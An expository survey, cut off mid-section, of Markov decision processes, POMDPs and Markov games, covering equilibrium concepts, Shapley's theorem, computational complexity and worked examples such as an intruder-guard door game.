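# Markov games, partially observable stochastic games and extensive-form games: choosing a model for a multiagent decision problem

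## What a model of several decision makers has to specify

Markov games, partially observable stochastic games and extensive-form games are mathematical models of situations in which several agents make decisions and each agent's result depends on what the others do. An agent, or player, can be a person, firm, robot or program, as long as it chooses among actions and some results are better for it than others. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, all players see the current state, and that state and their actions together determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), each player receives its own observation instead of seeing the state. An extensive-form game (EFG) is a tree of possible moves in which positions that the player to move cannot tell apart are grouped together.

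The models come from two fields. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from rewards, usually start from states, while game theorists usually start from the game tree. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that matches up the two vocabularies, traces the disagreements over notation to this difference, because game theorists derive states by grouping histories of play and reinforcement learning researchers derive the tree by playing the states forward. One situation often fits several of the models, and the choice among them affects the length of the description, what counts as a solution, and sometimes whether any computer could find one.

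### One decision maker

With a single agent, each of the three models reduces to one of two simpler ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the one-agent problem as a loop in which the agent chooses an action, receives an observation from the environment, updates its memory and chooses again. The agent's aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

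In the easier of the two models, the Markov decision process (MDP), the observation reveals the whole state. An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma, b_0)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it is delayed, and $b_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent therefore loses nothing by restricting itself to stationary policies, which depend only on the current state.

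Write $V^*(s)$ for the most that the agent can expect to collect, discounting included, from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr].$$

The best total reward from a state is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next state. The unknown $V^*$ appears on both sides of this equation, but we can find it by substituting any initial guess into the right-hand side to get a new guess, then repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the unique solution. An agent that always picks an action attaining the maximum in the equation plays optimally.

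Garrido-Merchán's smallest example is a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. For the middle cell, the Bellman equation is $V^* = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V^*$, so $V^* = 0.8/0.82$, or about 0.976. The value of the left-hand cell is about 0.857.

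This calculation is easy for two reasons. The agent can maximise in each state separately once it has the values of the states that follow, and it never needs to randomise, because an average over several actions cannot be better than the best of them. Both properties can fail when there is a second agent with its own rewards, and Garrido-Merchán attributes nearly every difficulty of the multiagent theory to one of these failures.

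Often the agent does not see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the tuple a finite set of observations $O$ and an observation function $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. All the agent has to go on is its action-observation history, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, and this sequence keeps growing. The usual remedy is a belief state $b$, which assigns to each state its probability given the history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one,

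$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $\propto$ stands for rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time reports which of two rooms holds an object, and the agent starts with even odds. One report of "left" moves its belief in the left room to 0.85. A second moves it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2)$, about 0.970. The agent can now forget the reports and keep the number.

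Karl Johan Åström proved in 1965 that replacing the history with a belief, a probability distribution over states, loses nothing: if beliefs are treated as states, the POMDP becomes an MDP, and an optimal policy for that MDP is optimal for the POMDP. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so $V^*$ cannot be listed in a table and updated entry by entry. This reduction is also for the one-agent case. With two players, each has to predict the other's actions, which depend on observations that only the other received, so a belief about the state of the world alone is not enough.

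### Three questions

A model with several players must specify what each player sees, how their rewards relate, and when they move. All players may see the state, or each may have only a partial view. The game is common-reward if all players receive identical rewards, zero-sum if the rewards cancel out so that one player's gain is the other's loss, and general-sum if neither restriction holds. Players may move simultaneously or take turns, with each seeing the previous move. A joint action consists of one action from each player.

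The three answers, about observation, rewards and timing, are independent. In chess, both players see everything, their interests are opposed and they move in turn. Two-player poker differs from chess only in observation, because each player holds private cards. If the two players instead take turns at a jigsaw puzzle that both want finished, only the rewards differ from chess. Repeated rock-paper-scissors differs from chess only in timing, because both players see every past round but move simultaneously. With one agent, the questions of rewards and timing disappear, so the MDP and the POMDP are enough.

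Timing affects what players can see in one case. Players who move simultaneously cannot see each other's current moves, so a little information is hidden even in a game where everyone sees the state, which is the situation before those moves.

Garrido-Merchán regards the reward structure as the most important of these choices, since "optimal" has a single clear meaning only when all rewards coincide. That is a fair judgement about which kind of solution to look for, but what the players observe affects how hard it is to find one at least as much, as the step from MDP to POMDP suggests.

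### The door game and its solution

An intruder picks the left or right door of a building while a guard picks one of the two to watch. The intruder receives a reward of 2 for picking the left door unguarded, 1 for the right door unguarded, and 0 for a watched door. The guard loses what the intruder gains, so the game is zero-sum. If both choose once and at the same time, there is no state to track, and a table of the intruder's rewards describes the whole game. Game theorists call this a normal-form game.

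| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| **Intruder goes left** | 0 | 2 |
| **Intruder goes right** | 1 | 0 |

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff against the other players' given strategies. Finding one is a single-agent problem, because the other players' strategies are fixed and can be treated as part of the environment. Against a guard who tosses a fair coin, the intruder's expected payoff is 1 for the left door and 1/2 for the right door, so the best response is to go left.

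In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by deviating alone. If players randomise, they do so independently. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomise. The door game has no equilibrium without randomising, because the intruder would rather switch whenever both pick the same door, and the guard would rather switch whenever they pick different doors.

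To find the equilibrium, let the guard watch left with probability $g$. The intruder then earns $2(1-g)$ on average by going left and $g$ by going right. If one of these were larger, the intruder would always take that door and the guard would do better to watch it, so at equilibrium the two are equal and $g = 2/3$. Now let the intruder go left with probability $x$. The guard loses $1-x$ on average by watching left and $2x$ by watching right. These must also be equal, so $x = 1/3$. The intruder wins an average of 2/3 per game.

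So the intruder mostly tries the less valuable door, while the guard mostly watches the more valuable one. At $g = 2/3$ the intruder is indifferent between the doors and has no reason of its own to mix them in the proportion 1 to 2, but the guard could exploit any other proportion. With general prizes $p$ for the left door and $q$ for the right, the same steps give $g = p/(p+q)$, $x = q/(p+q)$ and an average gain of $pq/(p+q)$.

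The intruder gets 2/3 in every equilibrium of this game, because the intruder can guarantee at least 2/3 by going left a third of the time, and the guard can hold the intruder to 2/3 by watching left two thirds of the time. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee equals the lowest amount the other can hold that player to. This amount is called the value of the game. Outside the zero-sum case, different equilibria of one game can pay the same player different amounts, so there is generally no such number.

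Other notions of solution let the players share a random signal. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a probability distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player privately only its own part, $a_i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by any rule $\phi$ that replaces a recommended action with another:

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}) \le \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(a) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \phi,$$

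where $u_i$ is player $i$'s reward and $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. A coarse correlated equilibrium has to withstand only those rules that always substitute the same action, so a player must decide whether to deviate before seeing the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

The signal can raise the players' total reward. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6; if only one does, the driver who goes straight gets 7 and the other gets 2; if neither does, both get 0. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest expected total reward, about 9.33, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Garrido-Merchán has the mediator recommend that both swerve half of the time, and that exactly one swerve the rest of the time, with either driver equally likely. A driver told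 to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will also swerve with probability 2/3, so either action has an expected reward of 14/3. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and the expected total rises to 10.5.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator always recommends the same action to both players, choosing each of the three with probability 1/3. Every round is a draw, and a player who instead commits in advance to any one action still averages 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will play rock too and can win with paper.

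In the door game, no signal helps either side. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, the intruder does at least as well as it would by always choosing the best single door against the guard's overall frequencies, which gives it at least 2/3. The same argument applied to the guard shows that the intruder gets at most 2/3. Signals help neither side in any two-player zero-sum game, so the correlated notions are useful only outside that class.

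When all players receive the same reward, a team optimum is a choice of strategies that maximizes that reward. Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating alone would raise everyone's reward above the maximum. But a Nash equilibrium can be far worse than the team optimum. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 0 if they both choose 0, a large positive reward if they both choose 1, and a negative reward if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium however large the positive reward is, because a player who switches to 1 alone gets the negative reward.

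### What a solution costs

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in that length, such as deciding whether an MDP, written out in full, has an optimal value of at least a given amount. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

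PPAD contains search problems in which a parity argument guarantees that a solution exists but gives no fast way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum payoff table is PPAD-complete, but a correlated equilibrium of the same table can be found with a linear program. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. Solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It includes some team problems with private observations.

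Whether a POMDP without a final step has at least a given value is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. With discounting, an algorithm can still approximate the value, because rewards far enough in the future contribute very little.

All these statements measure running time against the size of the written description, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what the description contains. Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the full reward table is therefore exponential in the number of players, and it is no longer polynomial in the input size if the input is a short formula that generates the table. The door game has the same problem as the number of rounds grows. Four numbers and a round count are enough to describe ten rounds by the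 rule of play, but the tree of everything that can happen has more than a million complete paths. A method whose running time is proportional to the size of the tree is fast relative to the tree but extremely slow relative to the short description.

Hardness results also differ in what they assume. NEXP is known to contain problems outside P, so no NEXP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Undecidability results are also unconditional. But a problem that is hard for NP, PPAD or PSPACE lacks a polynomial-time algorithm only if that class contains problems outside P, which nobody has proved. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counted P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity).

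Sharper bounds, which state how large the exponent must be, need stronger assumptions. One of the most popular was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is the work of an internal Claude model and comes with a formalisation in the proof checker Lean.

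Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most of the hundreds of lower bounds that rested on ETH need only a small change. The new algorithms run in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, and that exponent still outgrows $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. They therefore leave intact the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), an older conjecture from 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any such $\varepsilon$. For example, ETH ruled out 3-colouring an $n$-vertex graph in time $2^{o(n)}$, and SH rules out doing so in time $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$.

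Some lower bounds have been permanently disproved. Cluster Editing asks whether at most $k$ edge additions and deletions can turn a graph into separate, fully connected groups. ETH implied that no algorithm could solve it in time $2^{o(k)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the graph, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one.

None of this speeds up computation in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. But readers now learn less from a lower bound if they don't know its assumption. As a lower bound, "NP-hard" presupposes that P differs from NP, and an exponent that an older paper derives from ETH holds only if SH or some other hypothesis can replace ETH.

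## Markov games, where every player sees the state

In the door game of the previous section, the players choose once and the game ends. In most situations play continues, and what the players do now affects which choices they face later. A Markov game models this by extending an MDP to several agents. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined the version with two players and opposed rewards, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994) applied the model to agents that learn from rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it a Markov game, while game theorists usually call it a stochastic game, as Shapley did.

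### Definition and special cases

A Markov game is a tuple

$$(N, S, \{A_i\}_{i \in N}, T, \{R_i\}_{i \in N}, \gamma, b_0),$$

where $N$ is a finite set of players, $S$ is a finite set of states and $A_i$ is the finite set of player $i$'s actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R_i(s, a, s')$ is player $i$'s reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$ and the starting distribution $b_0$ have the same meaning as in an MDP. In each round all players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then receive their rewards and see the joint action and the next state.

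A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, unless it is stationary. Once every player has a policy, the value of a state for a player is the expected sum of that player's discounted rewards from that state onwards.

A Markov game with one player is an MDP. In a Markov game with one state, the players face the same payoff table in every round. If the door game repeats forever with $\gamma = 1/2$ and nothing that happens in one round affects the next, the intruder can guarantee 2/3 per round, or $(2/3)/(1 - 1/2) = 4/3$ in total. Hansen and Nie (2025) point out in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that, because one-state games are a special case, finding stationary equilibria of Markov games is at least as hard as finding equilibria of payoff tables.

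A Markov game also reduces to an MDP for one player when all the others commit to stationary policies. Averaging $T$ and $R_i$ over the others' actions gives the MDP's transition and reward functions, and an optimal policy for this MDP is a best response to the others' policies.

### Shapley's theorem

Suppose there are two players and $R_2 = -R_1$. Suppose also that we have a guess $V(s')$ at how much the rest of the game is worth to player 1 from each state $s'$. The decision in state $s$ then becomes a single payoff table, the stage game, with entries

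$$Q_V(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\,\bigl[R_1(s, a_1, a_2, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

By von Neumann's minimax theorem this table has a value, written $\operatorname{val}(Q_V(s, \cdot))$. Shapley's operator $\mathcal{M}$ replaces the old guess with the values of the stage games:

$$(\mathcal{M}V)(s) = \operatorname{val}(Q_V(s, \cdot)) = \max_{x} \min_{y} \sum_{a_1, a_2} x(a_1)\, y(a_2)\, Q_V(s, a_1, a_2),$$

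where $x$ and $y$ range over the probability distributions on the two players' actions. If player 2 has only one action, the minimum disappears and the operator performs the Bellman update of an MDP.

The operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. If the corresponding entries of two payoff tables differ by at most $\delta$, a strategy that guarantees player 1 an amount $w$ in one table guarantees at least $w - \delta$ in the other, so the values of the tables also differ by at most $\delta$. If two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, the entries of their stage games differ by at most $\gamma d$, so $\mathcal{M}V$ and $\mathcal{M}W$ also differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every state. Applying $\mathcal{M}$ repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration, therefore converges from any starting point to a unique $V^*$ with $\mathcal{M}V^*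 = V^*$.

It remains to show that both players can secure $V^*$. Suppose player 1 always plays an optimal mixture for the stage game built from $V^*$. Whatever player 2 does, even if its choices depend on the whole past, the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V^*$ of the next state is at least $V^*(s)$. Applying this inequality repeatedly over $k$ rounds shows that player 1's expected discounted reward in those rounds is at least $V^*(s) - \gamma^k \max_{s'} |V^*(s')|$, and the subtracted term goes to zero as $k$ grows. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $V^*(s)$. So every two-player zero-sum discounted Markov game has a value in each state, and both players have stationary optimal policies.

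The value is what player 1 can guarantee, and a pair of policies can give player 1 more or less than that. In a two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, Garrido-Merchán computes a value of about 4.74 for the first state, but one pair of policies gives player 1 about 6.71 from there because player 2 is not playing a best response. A program can score highly against the program it trained with for the same reason, so a high score does not show that either program plays well.

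Littman's learning algorithm, minimax-Q, applies Shapley's operator without knowing $T$ or the rewards in advance. It keeps an estimate of every entry of every stage game. When joint action $(a_1, a_2)$ in state $s$ yields reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, it moves the estimate for $(s, a_1, a_2)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \operatorname{val}(Q(s', \cdot))$. Szepesvári and Littman proved in 1999 that the estimates converge under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration.

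Shapley's own games had no discount factor. Instead, every round ended the game with some positive probability. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to stopping with probability $1 - \gamma$ after each round and adding up undiscounted rewards. Without discounting or stopping, stationary policies may not be enough. If the players care only about their long-run average reward per round, the value still exists and is the limit of the discounted values as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But in the "big match", which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957 and David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson analysed in 1968, a player needs unlimited memory to get close to that value.

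With more than two players, or with rewards that do not sum to zero, a stage game generally has no single value, so Shapley's argument fails. However, Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every finite discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. The proof uses a map that takes stationary policies and state values to updated values and to the policies that are optimal for one step given those values. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination of policies and values maps to itself, and those policies form an equilibrium. No player gains by deviating to a policy with memory either, because a player whose opponents use stationary policies faces an MDP. Unlike Shapley's proof, this one gives no procedure that converges to the solution.

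### The repeated door game

Now let the door game continue after every successful entry and end when the guard catches the intruder, with $\gamma = 1/2$. There are two states, "open" and "over", and the value of "over" is 0. Let $v$ be the intruder's value for "open". The stage game is the old table with $v/2$ added to each payoff where play continues.

| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
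|---|---|---|
| **Intruder goes left** | 0 | $2 + v/2$ |
| **Intruder goes right** | $1 + v/2$ | 0 |

The value of a door game with prizes $p$ and $q$ is $pq/(p+q)$, so

$$v = \frac{(2 + v/2)(1 + v/2)}{3 + v}.$$

Multiplying out gives $3v^2 + 6v - 8 = 0$, whose positive root is $v = \sqrt{33}/3 - 1$, or about 0.915.

Value iteration reaches the same number without any algebra. Starting from $v = 0$, the right-hand side gives 0.667, the value of the one-shot game. Substituting that gives 0.848, and the next results are 0.897, 0.910 and 0.914. By the contraction argument, the error at least halves each time. Here it shrinks to about 27 per cent of its previous size, because under optimal play the intruder survives a round with probability about 0.53, and discounting halves the weight of the next round.

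The guard now watches the left door with probability $(7 - \sqrt{33})/2$, about 0.628, and the intruder goes left with probability $(\sqrt{33} - 5)/2$, about 0.372. In the one-shot game these probabilities were 0.667 and 0.333. Both players mix more evenly because survival adds the same amount to both prizes, which lowers the value of the left door relative to the right.

### Exact and approximate solutions

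The description of the repeated door game contains only whole numbers and 1/2, but the game's value and optimal probabilities are irrational. An algorithm cannot print such numbers in full, but it can approximate the value or decide whether the value is at least some threshold, such as 0.915 (it is not, since $v \approx 0.91485$). These two tasks differ greatly in computational complexity.

Approximation at a fixed discount factor is easy. If no reward exceeds $M$ in size, no value exceeds $M/(1-\gamma)$, so $k$ rounds of value iteration from zero leave an error of at most $\gamma^k M/(1-\gamma)$. In the repeated door game that is $4/2^k$, which falls below one millionth after 22 rounds. Each round solves one linear program per state, and the number of rounds grows linearly with the number of digits we want. The number of rounds also grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A discount factor of $1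 - 2^{-50}$ takes about 50 binary digits to write down, but the bound then guarantees a small error only after more than $2^{50}$ rounds. When the discount factor is part of the input in binary, the best known result is that approximation is in UEOPL, a subclass of PPAD. The solution to a problem in UEOPL lies at the end of a path that an algorithm can follow step by step but that may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this case.

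An approximate answer is also easy to check. Let the intruder go left with probability 0.372, and suppose the rest of the game is worth at least 0.91 to the intruder. The intruder then expects at least $0.628 \times (1 + 0.455) \approx 0.914$ if the guard watches left and $0.372 \times (2 + 0.455) \approx 0.913$ if the guard watches right. Both exceed 0.91, so the value is at least 0.91. Now let the guard watch left with probability 0.628, and suppose the rest of the game is worth at most 0.92. The intruder then expects at most about 0.915 from going left and 0.917 from going right, so the value is at most 0.92.

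*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) uses certificates of this kind for games with long-run average rewards. These games behave like discounted games whose discount factor is so close to 1 that writing it out takes exponentially many digits. Asadi and Chatterjee represent such numbers as short sums of powers of two and show that suitable policies and bounds always have short descriptions. An algorithm can therefore check an approximate value in polynomial time, whereas earlier methods also needed a subroutine for NP-complete problems. Finding the certificate may still take much longer than checking it.

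Threshold questions are harder because they require distinguishing numbers that may be extremely close together. Take the question of whether the repeated door game is worth more than some number $c$. The answer is yes exactly when there are real numbers $x$ between 0 and 1 and $L > c$ such that

$$L \le (1-x)(1 + L/2) \quad \text{and} \quad L \le x(2 + L/2).$$

Here $x$ is the intruder's probability of going left and $L$ is a lower bound on the value, as in the check above. This is not a linear program because it multiplies the unknowns $x$ and $L$. The same translation reduces the threshold question for every zero-sum discounted Markov game to the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of problems that reduce to it, called ∃ℝ, lies between NP and PSPACE, so polynomial memory is enough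 to answer threshold questions exactly.

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, showed that exact solution is also at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether $\sqrt{d_1} + \dots + \sqrt{d_n} \le k$ for given positive integers. The sum may be so close to $k$ that a computer needs a huge number of digits to tell which is larger, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number always suffices. The problem has been open since the 1970s and is not known to be in NP.

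Games can encode such sums. The value of the repeated door game contains $\sqrt{33}$, and with prizes $p$ and $q$ the value is $\bigl(\sqrt{(p+q)^2 + 12pq} - (p+q)\bigr)/3$. Several roots can be added by placing a new state before $n$ separate games, with every joint action there leading to each game with probability $1/n$. The value of the new state is $\gamma/n$ times the sum of the games' values. *Beyond Optimality* (2026) uses a full reduction by Etessami and Yannakakis, in which the value of a simultaneous-move game equals $D + E\sum_i \sqrt{a_i}$ for numbers $D$ and $E$, so comparing that value with a threshold decides the square-root comparison.

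Both bounds improved in 2026. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) proves that ∃ℝ lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. The first level of this hierarchy contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of a computation's possible random choices lead to "yes", and each further level may use the level below as a subroutine. The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. ChatGPT wrote almost all of Meiburg's proof, and about a week later OpenAI completed a similar proof with a weaker bound, the 26th level. Meiburg's result also improves the upper bound for the threshold question for discounted games from PSPACE to the fourth level.

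Asadi and Chatterjee raised the lower bound by showing that threshold questions are at least as hard as PosSLP, a problem to which square-root comparison reduces. The input to PosSLP is a short program that starts from 0 and 1 and repeatedly adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results, and the question is whether the final integer is positive. Repeated squaring can give that integer exponentially many digits. The central step of the proof is to construct a state whose value encodes the product of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Given two existing states with values $1/2 + x/2$ and $1/2 + y/2$, they construct a $2 \times 2$ stage game with value $1/2 + xy/16$, in which the first player's optimal mixture depends on $y$ and the second player's depends on $x$.

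The theorem concerns games in which player 1 wants to reach a target state or maximise a long-run average, but the hardness result also holds for any fixed rational discount factor. Every play in the construction ends within a bounded number of steps, so adding waiting states can make all plays the same length, say $n$ steps. Multiplying the final reward by $\gamma^{-n}$ then cancels the discount.

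These results leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Elder (2026), in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, lists polynomial-time square-root comparison as still open as of late November. Elder also explains why OpenAI's new strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, published the same week, does not solve it. The number of arithmetic steps in this algorithm does not depend on the size of the input numbers, but stating the comparison as a linear program would require writing the square roots themselves into the input.

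The exact problem hardly matters for most applications, because it is hard only when the value almost equals the threshold. In Asadi and Chatterjee's construction, nine squarings in a row produce a state whose value exceeds 1/2 by only $2^{-1534}$. Nobody estimates rewards that accurately, so an approximate value is just as useful. Hansen and Nie list several classes of games in which the problem does not arise because rational inputs always allow rational solutions, including two-player games in which only one player's actions affect the next state. The repeated door game is not in that class, because both players' choices determine whether play continues.

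### What the state must contain

Everything above assumes that the state contains all of the past that matters for the future. For every history and every joint action, this requires

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $r_t$ stands for the rewards of all players in round $t$. Two histories that end in the same state must give the same chances of what comes next.

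Suppose each prize in the repeated door game exists only once, so an intruder who has taken the left prize finds that room empty. A model with only the states "open" and "over" still gives a value of 0.915. But the reward for entering an unguarded left door is now 2 or 0, depending on what happened earlier, so the condition fails. The correct state also records which prizes remain. Once only one is left, the guard can watch its door forever and the intruder gets nothing more. A successful first entry is therefore worth only its own prize, and the value of the game is 2/3.

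The error also makes the guard play badly. A guard who uses the smaller model's mixture in every round still watches the left door with probability 0.628 after the left prize is gone. The intruder can then take one prize and come back for the other, for an expected total of about 0.861, 29 per cent more than the correct value. No other fixed mixture does better for the guard, because the guard needs different mixtures in different situations.

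In principle, the whole history can always serve as the state, which satisfies the Markov condition by construction. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Even a carefully chosen state space can be large. If there are $m$ prizes and each can be taken only once, the state must distinguish $2^m$ sets of remaining prizes. Whether a situation can usefully be modeled as a Markov game therefore depends largely on whether a small enough state satisfies the condition.

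The condition applies only to the rules of the game. The players may remember the past, and then a stationary policy may not be a best response. For example, a guard in the original repeated door game might first watch the right door and afterwards always watch the door the intruder used last. An intruder who alternates between left and right, starting with left, is never caught and collects $2 + 1/2 + 2/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 10/3$. The best stationary policy is to go left every time, which earns 2 before the guard catches the intruder in the second round. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, because the optimal stationary policy still guarantees 0.915 against every guard. Exploiting a particular guard with a memory is a different problem. Garrido-Merchán notes that it becomes an MDP again if the state includes the opponent's memory, and a POMDP if the player cannot observe that memory.

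When the players' rewards are not opposed, memory can also create new equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 each and two who both defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Repeating this game forever gives a Markov game with one state, and its only stationary equilibrium is for both players to always defect. But if $\gamma \ge 1/2$, it is also an equilibrium for both to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, because cooperating earns $3/(1-\gamma)$ and defecting at once earns $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Fink and Takahashi's theorem guarantees that a stationary equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one or that people will play it.

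Opponents that learn during play cause a similar difficulty. A learning agent that treats the other players as part of its environment faces transition probabilities and rewards that change as their policies change, even though it sees the full state. The convergence proofs for single-agent learning algorithms then no longer apply. Garrido-Merchán regards this as a failure of the model rather than of any particular algorithm.

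A Markov game cannot model relevant facts that only some players know, because every player sees the state. Suppose only the guard knows whether the left door has an alarm. The state has to include the alarm because it affects what happens next, but then the intruder would know about it too. A POSG can keep such a fact in the state and hide it from some players.

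## Shared, opposed and mixed rewards in Markov games

Shapley's theorem covers two players with opposed rewards. Even when every player still sees the state, changing only the rewards changes what counts as a solution and how much computation is needed to find one.

### Shared rewards

If all players receive the same reward $R$ and a single controller picks the joint action, the Markov game is an MDP with action set $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$. Its Bellman equation takes the maximum over joint actions.

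Craig Boutilier introduced this model in 1996 as the multiagent Markov decision process. A linear program solves it in time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. With 100 states and ten players who have five actions each, there are 9,765,625 joint actions. The transition function then has almost $10^{11}$ entries, and each additional player with five actions multiplies that number by five.

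A shorter description of the game does not make it easier to solve. For example, a 3-SAT formula can be written as a game with a single state, where each player sets one variable to true or false and the shared reward is the number of clauses satisfied. The description is only as long as the formula, but finding the best joint action is NP-hard. The players could instead improve their policies one at a time, each solving an MDP over its own actions while the other policies stay fixed. This process can get stuck at any Nash equilibrium, and some equilibria are far worse than the team optimum.

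If each player has its own controller, the best achievable value stays the same, because all players see the state and each can carry out its part of an optimal joint policy without communication. With private observations, this value generally falls. But the controllers must all follow the same joint policy. For example, suppose two movers repeatedly carry a sofa through one of two doors, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Both receive 1 if they head for the same door and 0 otherwise.

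| | Mover 2 goes left | Mover 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Mover 1 goes left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Mover 1 goes right** | 0 | 1 |

The MDP has value 10 and two optimal joint actions. If mover 1's program returns "both left" and mover 2's returns "both right", each has solved the MDP correctly, but together they collect nothing. If each tosses a coin in every round, which is also a Nash equilibrium, their expected value is 5. Garrido-Merchán writes that the reduction to an MDP preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal joint action each agent will pick. The difficulty of arriving at one equilibrium among several is called equilibrium selection.

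A convention agreed in advance, such as taking the alphabetically first of the optimal joint actions, removes the problem. Memory nearly removes it too, because the movers can toss coins until they first match and then repeat the door that worked. Their expected total $W$ then satisfies $W = \tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0.9\,W$, so $W \approx 9.09$. This is about 9 per cent less than the 10 they would get with a convention, and the loss grows with the penalty for a mismatch.

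Rewards can differ between players and still behave much like shared ones. Suppose each mover also pays a private cost for one of the doors. The rewards are no longer equal, but when a mover switches doors, its reward changes by exactly as much as the quantity "1 for a match, minus both costs" does. In a Markov potential game, one function $\Phi$ of the joint policy tracks every player's incentives in this way:

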